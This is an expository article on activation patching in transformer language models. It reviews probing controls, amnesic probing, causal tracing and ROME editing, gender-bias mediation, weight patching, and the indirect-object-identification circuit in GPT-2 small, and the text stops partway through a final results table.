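# Activation patching as a causal test of learned representations in transformers, and its limits

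## What a patching experiment does and the question it answers

Activation patching is a technique for finding out how a neural network produces its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and then writes those numbers into the network while it processes a different input. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the copied numbers carried information that mattered to the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

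An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of a model produces on a given input. It holds a great deal of information, and researchers can read out much of it with simple tools, but this does not show that the model uses that information. Activation patching is meant to test whether it does.

### Information a model holds but may not use

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier. A researcher runs the model on many labelled sentences, records the activation at a chosen layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label (noun or verb, past or present tense) from the activation alone. The model itself stays frozen. According to the survey of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

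A probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the activation encodes. Given enough training data, a flexible classifier can learn a task by itself and use the activation only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, matching the size of the real part-of-speech tag set, and kept that tag fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. On real part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real score and its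 control score its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, one of the neural-network probes scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

A control task helps researchers choose a trustworthy probe. It can't show what the model does with the information the probe finds, because the researchers don't change anything inside the model or look at its output.

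Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, came closer to that question by building tasks on which a given property could not help. They trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tracking tense was no use to the network. A probe could still tell past from present in one such network's sentence vectors 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the probe's accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

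They also made an artificial version in which two strings of the letters a and b "entail" each other if they begin with the same letter. They inserted a c into half the strings at random. The c didn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, and more easily in networks with larger vectors. These were bag-of-words and recurrent networks, not transformers, so the result shows that networks can encode a property that the task doesn't require, but not how often today's models do.

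In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer from Google, instead of only reading them out. If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no new linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

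| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

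The intact score is so high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word masked, the score drops to about 57%, but the pattern is broadly similar. The two phrase rows show that probes easily find phrase boundaries, yet BERT's last step predicts words just as well without them. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much removing it hurt word prediction, though six properties are a small sample for a correlation.

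The results in the other rows have held up less well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table and found that, for two of them, random removal did more harm than targeted removal. The old procedure removed too much, needing 779 projections to erase dependency labels. Two newer erasure methods need only 41, one per label. With these methods, word prediction accuracy fell only to 79.5% or 86.8%, while random removal on the same scale left it near 94%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical dependencies, but far less than the 2020 figure of 7.1% suggested.

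Erasure therefore tests whether the model uses a property, but the experimenter has the awkward task of removing that property and nothing else. Patching instead inserts a value that the same model computed on another input.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then processes these vectors using the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

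Attention heads and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) both add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes a weighted mixture of information from the residual streams at its own position and earlier ones, then adds it to the stream at its own position. MLP layers work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a normalising step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also approximately a sum, to which each head and MLP layer contributes.

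Here, "component" means any part of the model whose activation an experimenter can overwrite: one attention head, one MLP layer, or the whole residual stream at a given layer and position.

### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a pair of prompts that has become a common example. The model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A patching experiment on this pair could test which components carry the identity of the landmark.

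1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and cache the activations, that is, store them. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits. This is the corrupted run. (There is nothing wrong with the prompt. The word only marks it as the one from which the behaviour under study, answering "Paris", is missing.)
3. Run "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one from the cache, and let every later layer compute as usual from the altered state.
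4. Compare the logits of this patched run with those of the corrupted run.

The experimenter then repeats the last two steps for the next component, usually sweeping over all the layers and positions. A patch at the fifth token makes sense only if the fifth tokens of both prompts play matching roles, so Zhang and Nanda pick replacements with the same number of tokens.

Let f be the model, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt and c(x) the component's activation on x. The corrupted run computes f(x′). The patched run computes f(x′ | do(c(x′) = c(x))), where "do" is causal-inference notation for fixing a quantity at a chosen value instead of the one it would naturally take.

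*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts run patching experiments, gives a worked example. It copies the residual stream at layer 20 from the token "Tower" into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", even though the prompt still contains "Colosseum".

### Scoring the result

Most patches do not flip the answer outright, so experimenters need a scale. The common choice is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Taking a difference cancels out anything that raises all city names equally. To compare across prompts, Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

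(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. This patch therefore moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from its corrupted value, which favours "Rome", to its clean value, which favours "Paris".

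A score of 0.75 does not mean that the component holds three quarters of the information. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, scores for different components need not add up to 1, and a single score can be above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean behaviour, or below 0 if it pushes the model the other way.

A patch can appear to restore half the behaviour without adding any information about Paris, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", with a logit difference of −4. If a patch simply disrupts the computation so that the model no longer favours either city, the difference rises to 0 and the formula gives (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately to see whether "Paris" rose or "Rome" only fell.

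### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. In the example, an experimenter would run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Colosseum run, then check whether the model still predicts "Paris".

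In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, a successful denoising patch shows that the activation was *sufficient to restore* the behaviour, since putting it back was enough even with everything else left as the corrupted prompt made it. A noising patch that damages the behaviour shows that the activation was *necessary to maintain* it, since the model stopped answering "Paris" when this one activation was wrong and everything else was left clean.

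"Sufficient" is a weaker claim here than it sounds, because an activation late in the model already contains the results of earlier layers, and copying it copies those results too. In the extreme case, patching the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token, always gives a score of exactly 1, since only the logits remain to be read off. A high denoising score at a late layer therefore shows that the answer is present by that layer, but it is little evidence of where the model computed it.

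"Necessary" here means that the model's choice of "Paris" over "Rome" depends on the activation for one pair of prompts, or one family of pairs. It doesn't mean that the model needs the activation to talk about landmarks. Necessity and sufficiency also don't imply each other, because patching gives different results in the two directions when components only work jointly or can stand in for one another.

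### How patching differs from ablation

Ablation removes the information in an activation by replacing the activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another randomly chosen input. Researchers then measure whether the model performs worse.

One activation can serve many purposes. Heimersheim and Nanda list a few of the facts that a model has to represent about "The Colosseum is in": the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states where something is. Zeroing an activation will worsen the model's output if the model needs it for any of these. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and a patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, so the experimenter chooses which fact to test by choosing the corrupted prompt. Patching cannot detect components that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as one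 that makes the model name a place, whichever place it is.

Ablating with a value from another random prompt is mechanically the same operation as noising, differing only in how deliberately the experimenter picked the prompt.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used probing, ablation and patching on the same small models, so the methods can be compared directly. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode each position's nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Ablating the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy in the models trained on the harder task, and ablating a few of the directions for distance barely reduced it. Blocking a single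 attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Patching located this step in the second layer's attention, since clean activations from just after it restored everything, while those from before it restored nothing.

Further interventions on the attention mechanism indicated that information about depth and distance helps to determine where the second layer attends, so Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the models ignore it. An ablation that has no effect at one place is weak evidence about the whole model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Mamba-130M, a language model that is not a transformer. Copying in the whole activation near the end of the network recovered about 98% of the logit gap, but removing the direction a probe had found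 there, or up to 32 of the main directions of variation, did little harm. The high recovery is not very surprising, because only one block of the network comes after the patch. The ablation results are more useful, since they show how poorly a probe's direction can represent the mechanism.

### The names of the method

Papers use a confusing number of names for activation patching. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising, and Heimersheim and Nanda add resample ablation. "Activation patching" is the best general term because some of the others have narrower meanings. Causal tracing is the 2022 method of Kevin Meng and colleagues, who made their corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the input token vectors. An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the experimenter predicts beforehand from a hypothesised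 algorithm.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a model "represents" something can mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

1. The information is present in the activation.
2. Changing this activation changes the output.
3. The activation carries this particular variable, and not just something that happens to accompany it.
4. The model uses the variable in this way on ordinary inputs, when nobody is patching anything.

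In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and asked whether the models choose a rhyme at the line break, before writing any of the second line.

A probe is enough to show that information is present in an activation. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break in the largest model they tested from each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B). In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to rhyming. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that if every probe anyone tries fails, this is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent.

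Patching tests whether changing the activation changes the output, and it revealed a difference between the three models that a probe alone would have missed. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet on a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, at any layer. Those two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, where patches worked well throughout. The Gemma figure is based on five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin of error (48% to 78%), but no plausible error would close the gap with the other two models.

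To claim that an activation carries a *particular* variable, one has to rule out other explanations, including that the intervention's effects are "explainable by mere perturbations" (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Ma and Rui tested this at the last word of the line by replacing its activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither control produced the target rhyme at more than a negligible rate, while real patches at the same position reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. The content of the patch therefore matters, but it is less certain what that content is. A couplet line ending in "fear" differs from one ending in "fright" in its sound, its last word and that word's meaning, and copying a whole activation copies all of these. The model might be storing a rhyme sound at the line break, a planned final word, or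 only the identity of the word it has to rhyme with.

The claim that a model ordinarily uses a representation is the hardest to establish, because every patch creates a situation that would not otherwise occur. Ma and Rui have some indirect evidence for Gemma-3-27B. Around layer 30, patches at the last word stop working just as patches at the line break begin to work. From that layer on, the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere other than the last word, and the line break is the obvious candidate. They still list as an open question whether the model uses the representation at the line break in normal generation, or whether it has an effect only when an experimenter puts it there.

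## Experiments that locate a behaviour inside a trained model

In most patching experiments, researchers start from an observed behaviour and search for the model components responsible. Three studies from 2020 to 2022, on gender bias, factual recall and a small grammatical task, shaped much of the later work. All three used versions of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

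### Gender bias as a mediated effect

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its method from the statistics of medical trials. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator, from the rest of its effect. Vig and colleagues treated a change of wording as the drug, a neuron or attention head as the aspirin, and the model's output as the patient's health.

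Causal effects are easier to measure in language models than in patients, because an experimenter can run a model on the same sentence any number of times, with any component set to any value. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they have to estimate the drug's effect under assumptions.

One of their prompts was "The nurse said that", which a model can continue with "he" or "she". They measured bias as the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. In their worked example, the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "nurse" changed to "man", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They then defined three effects, each as a proportional change from the original ratio:

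- **Total effect:** change "nurse" to "man" and let everything follow. Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- **Indirect effect of a component:** keep "nurse" in the prompt, but give the component the value it would have had with "man".
- **Direct effect:** change the prompt to "man", but hold the component at its "nurse" value.

The indirect effect is measured by patching a component's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. The direct effect is measured by patching from the "nurse" run into the "man" run, which shows how much of the change in output occurs without the component. "Direct" therefore covers every route through the model that avoids the component, including routes that pass through other components.

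For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and patched neurons at the position of the profession word. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so training produced nearly all of it. Patching the most influential 4% of neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of these influential neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The early layers were almost certain to matter, however, because patching the whole embedding at that position turns "nurse" into "man".

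The neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, far short of 112.3, which Vig and colleagues took as a sign that neurons amplify one another. Some of this gap comes from how they measured bias. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Two neurons that each raise the logit difference by 1 have separate effects of about 1.7 but a joint effect of about 6.4, even though neither influences the other.

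The experiments on attention heads used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In the continuation "was caring", "she" refers to the nurse, while in "was screaming" she is the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched only the attention weights, which determine how much the pronoun's position takes from each earlier word. Patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical candidate, and another attended to the words just after it. Unlike the neurons' effects, the heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect.

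Ten of the 144 heads can match the total effect without accounting for everything that happens, because many of the other heads reduced the effect. Vig and colleagues also dropped the prompts on which the total effect was negative or small, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. The sparse pattern also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Whether it appeared in BERT depended on how they scored the candidate continuations.

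### Factual recall and causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. They tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on 1,000 factual statements. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

The researchers used noise instead of a second prompt. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This usually made the model get the answer wrong. They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

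On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also raised the probability, as expected. The new finding was the peak in recovery in the middle of the model, several words before the answer.

Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at only 1.6. These figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, so they locate the effect only to within a band of layers. Zhang and Nanda later found a weaker peak when they replaced the subject with another name instead of adding noise.

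Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs at the last subject token do necessary processing or only pass information along. They restored the residual stream at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. A clean state therefore seems to need processing by the middle MLP layers before it is useful, after which those layers matter much less. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern.

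From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts. When the model processes the last token of a subject, these layers take in a representation of the subject and add its remembered properties to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

Their next test was to change the weights. An MLP layer ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix W, which Meng and colleagues treated as a lookup table: a key vector k goes in and a value vector v comes out. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one entry. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes these steps:

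1. Find the key by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token over a set of short texts ending in "Space Needle".
2. Find a value by optimisation: a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token, without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is scaled so that the new matrix turns k into exactly v, and C limits the disturbance to other keys.

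After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of 10,000 edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is poor evidence for the theory of how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder set of false statements, where ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without changing answers about other subjects. The other methods failed on one of these two measures.

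*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied harder tests of whether an edit changes a fact or only a pattern of words. For example, an edit that changes the fact of Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome should also affect answers to questions that start from Rome. The editing method ROME scored much lower on these reversed questions and on questions that used synonyms. Its edits mostly changed the association between the particular words involved.

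### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored a given part of the network. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured how well the edit worked.

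By default, ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6, because tracing effects are large there on average. Across the 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range that editing methods normally use, but editing around layer 6 still worked.

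The correlation needs careful interpretation because nearly all the edits succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. With scores this high, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the apparent importance of layer choice probably comes from edits failing at layer 28.

This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other kinds of edit. One edit erased the known answer, and another strengthened it. A third, called fact forcing, trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, which is as close as an edit can come to causal tracing. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success a regression could explain from the choice of layer alone, and from the layer and the tracing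 effect together.

| Edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase the answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The 3.2 points in the last row were the largest gain for any combination. On paraphrases of the edited prompt, ROME's success varied far more within each layer, and tracing still added only 2.4 points. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either. Hase and colleagues found similar results for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

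Meng and colleagues had already suggested that the middle layers were interchangeable, so successful edits at several of them don't contradict their theory. Successful edits at layers 1 and 25 of 28 are harder to reconcile with it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. If so, a successful edit shows that the chosen layer can supply the answer, but not that it normally does. A rank-one edit also resembles patching a single direction in an activation, which can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

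This matters beyond facts, since researchers often confirm that they have found the right component by editing it and watching the behaviour change. If edits also succeed where tracing finds nothing, that confirmation is weak evidence unless someone tries the same edit elsewhere. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing gives useful information about where activations carry a fact, but they treat where best to change the fact as a separate question.

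### Where a signal takes effect and which weights store it

A component's activation depends on its weights and the input it receives from earlier layers. Both runs in an ordinary patching experiment use the same weights, so any difference between the component's two activations must originate in the prompts. A patch can show that the component carries or transforms that difference, but further evidence is needed to show that its weights store the knowledge behind the answer.

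Restoring an attention head's output could bring back "Seattle", and so make the head look essential, even if its weights contained nothing about Seattle or the Space Needle. The head might copy whatever city name is encoded at the subject to the end of the prompt, in which case it would copy "Paris" just as well.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separated the two questions by comparing models instead of prompts. They took a base model and a version of it with further training that made it better at following instructions. For the same input, they could then make either of two changes to the base model:

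- copy in the *activation* of one head or neuron from the trained version, which shows where the signal takes effect;
- copy in the *weights* of that head or neuron, leaving its input as the base model supplies it, which shows whether the further training wrote something useful into those weights.

Following an instruction takes many words, so Sun and colleagues scored patches using the model's internal activations instead of a single output token. They averaged the difference between the trained model's activations with and without an instruction to get a direction, and checked that adding this direction could produce the behaviour. They then scored each patch by how much closer it brought the base model's activation to that direction, as a share of the gap between the base and trained models.

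The two kinds of patch identified different parts of the network. The weights that helped produce the instruction signal were mostly in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on, and later components turned it into text. An experimenter using only activation patching could easily have concluded that the middle heads held knowledge that was actually in earlier layers.

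Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, so their results don't settle where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The method also detects only differences between the two models. If the base model already had the weights for some part of the skill, copying those weights from the trained model would change nothing. Still, the experiment gives a reason tracing and editing could disagree without either being wrong, since tracing follows a signal through activations and ROME changes weights.

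More recent work also suggests that a fact is seldom stored in one small part of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) traced what individual neurons contribute to a model's output and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

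They also found that, across most of the model, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to another layer. This may help with a question Hase and colleagues left open, which is why an edit can work at so many depths when later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. If a vector added at layer 5 means much the same as one added at layer 15, it is less surprising that an edit can work at either layer.

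### A circuit for indirect object identification

Causal tracing identifies which parts of a model are important. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain an entire behaviour, including how the important components work together. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The answer is the name that appears only once, so a simple procedure is enough: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

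*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports experiments on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, using sentences made from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter test, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking it above every other word.

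Wang and colleagues made corrupted prompts by replacing only the names in a sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

### Path patching

If an experimenter noises one head and the logit difference falls, the head may have been adding "Mary" to the output directly or supplying information to a later head that does so. An experimenter can't distinguish these cases with an ordinary patch, because every later layer recomputes from the altered state. The indirect effect that Vig and colleagues measure has the same limitation, since it includes everything that happens after the mediator.

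Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effects from its indirect ones. The experimenter chooses one head as the sender and either the final residual stream or the input to some later heads as the receiver.

1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and on the three-name prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the three-name run. Hold every other head at its original value, so that no other head can react to the change. Record what reaches the receiver.
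3. Run the IOI prompt once more. Give the receiver the recorded input, change nothing else, and let the rest of the model compute normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

Any drop must have come through paths from sender to receiver that contain no other attention head. These paths may include MLP layers, because the method recomputes them, so a "direct" effect here is one that no other attention head mediates.

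The receiver can also be a single input of a head. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from its own position with a key from each earlier position, then uses those weights to mix the values from those positions. Path patching into the queries tests what influences where the head attends, and patching into the values tests what influences the information it moves.

### The heads and what they do

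Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that influenced them, and repeated the process. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
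|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | From each token to the one before | Record the first "John" at the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
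| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last word to the names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | From the last word to various names | Take over if the name movers are knocked out |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, 59% of their attention went to the right name, and the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score. Wang and colleagues also tested copying separately from the IOI task. They took the residual stream at a name, early in the model, and computed what a name mover would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

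Path patching revealed the role of the S-inhibition heads, none of which stood out in the search for heads that act directly on the output. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the logit difference fell sharply, and the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer mainly by changing where other heads attend.

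The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads also attend to repeats in random strings of tokens, but say they left out some further checks for lack of time. Earlier research had found that induction heads continue a repeated sequence. After seeing A followed by B, they predict B the next time A appears. In this circuit they help to mark a repeated name, so a head's role in one task may not be its role in another. The negative name movers were unexpected, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

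### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour the 26 heads explain by replacing every other head's activation with its average over three-name prompts. The circuit alone produced a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance, which they call faithfulness.

Faithfulness is a fairly easy test to pass. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, even though those heads plainly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues added a harder test, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. When they removed randomly chosen heads or whole groups of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal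 left the two with logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which the experimenters kept running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. The 26 heads show how information about the names moves between positions, but they show much less about what happens to it at each position.

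If this explanation is right and the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives away a bottle of milk. When they inserted a sentence between the two events saying that Mary had a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

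### What the located activations carry

Like the rhyme patches of Ma and Rui, each patch in these experiments carried over everything that differed between two runs at the chosen place. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender, and also in that only "nurse" is an occupation. Noise on "The Space Needle" hides the city, but also the fact that the subject is a tower, or a landmark at all. Replacing the names in an IOI prompt can change who the people are and remove the repetition and the position of the repeated name together. When such a patch changes the answer, the experimenter can conclude that these activations carry some part of the difference between these prompts and that the output depends on it, but cannot tell which part from that result alone.

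Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from a particular *name* ("John") or a particular *position* (wherever "John" first appeared). In ordinary IOI prompts the two always go together, so they wrote prompts that separate them. Swapping the first two names, for example, moves the first "John" to a different position but keeps "John" as the repeated name. They then patched the four heads' outputs from these prompts into the original run and measured the logit difference.

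| Name information | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

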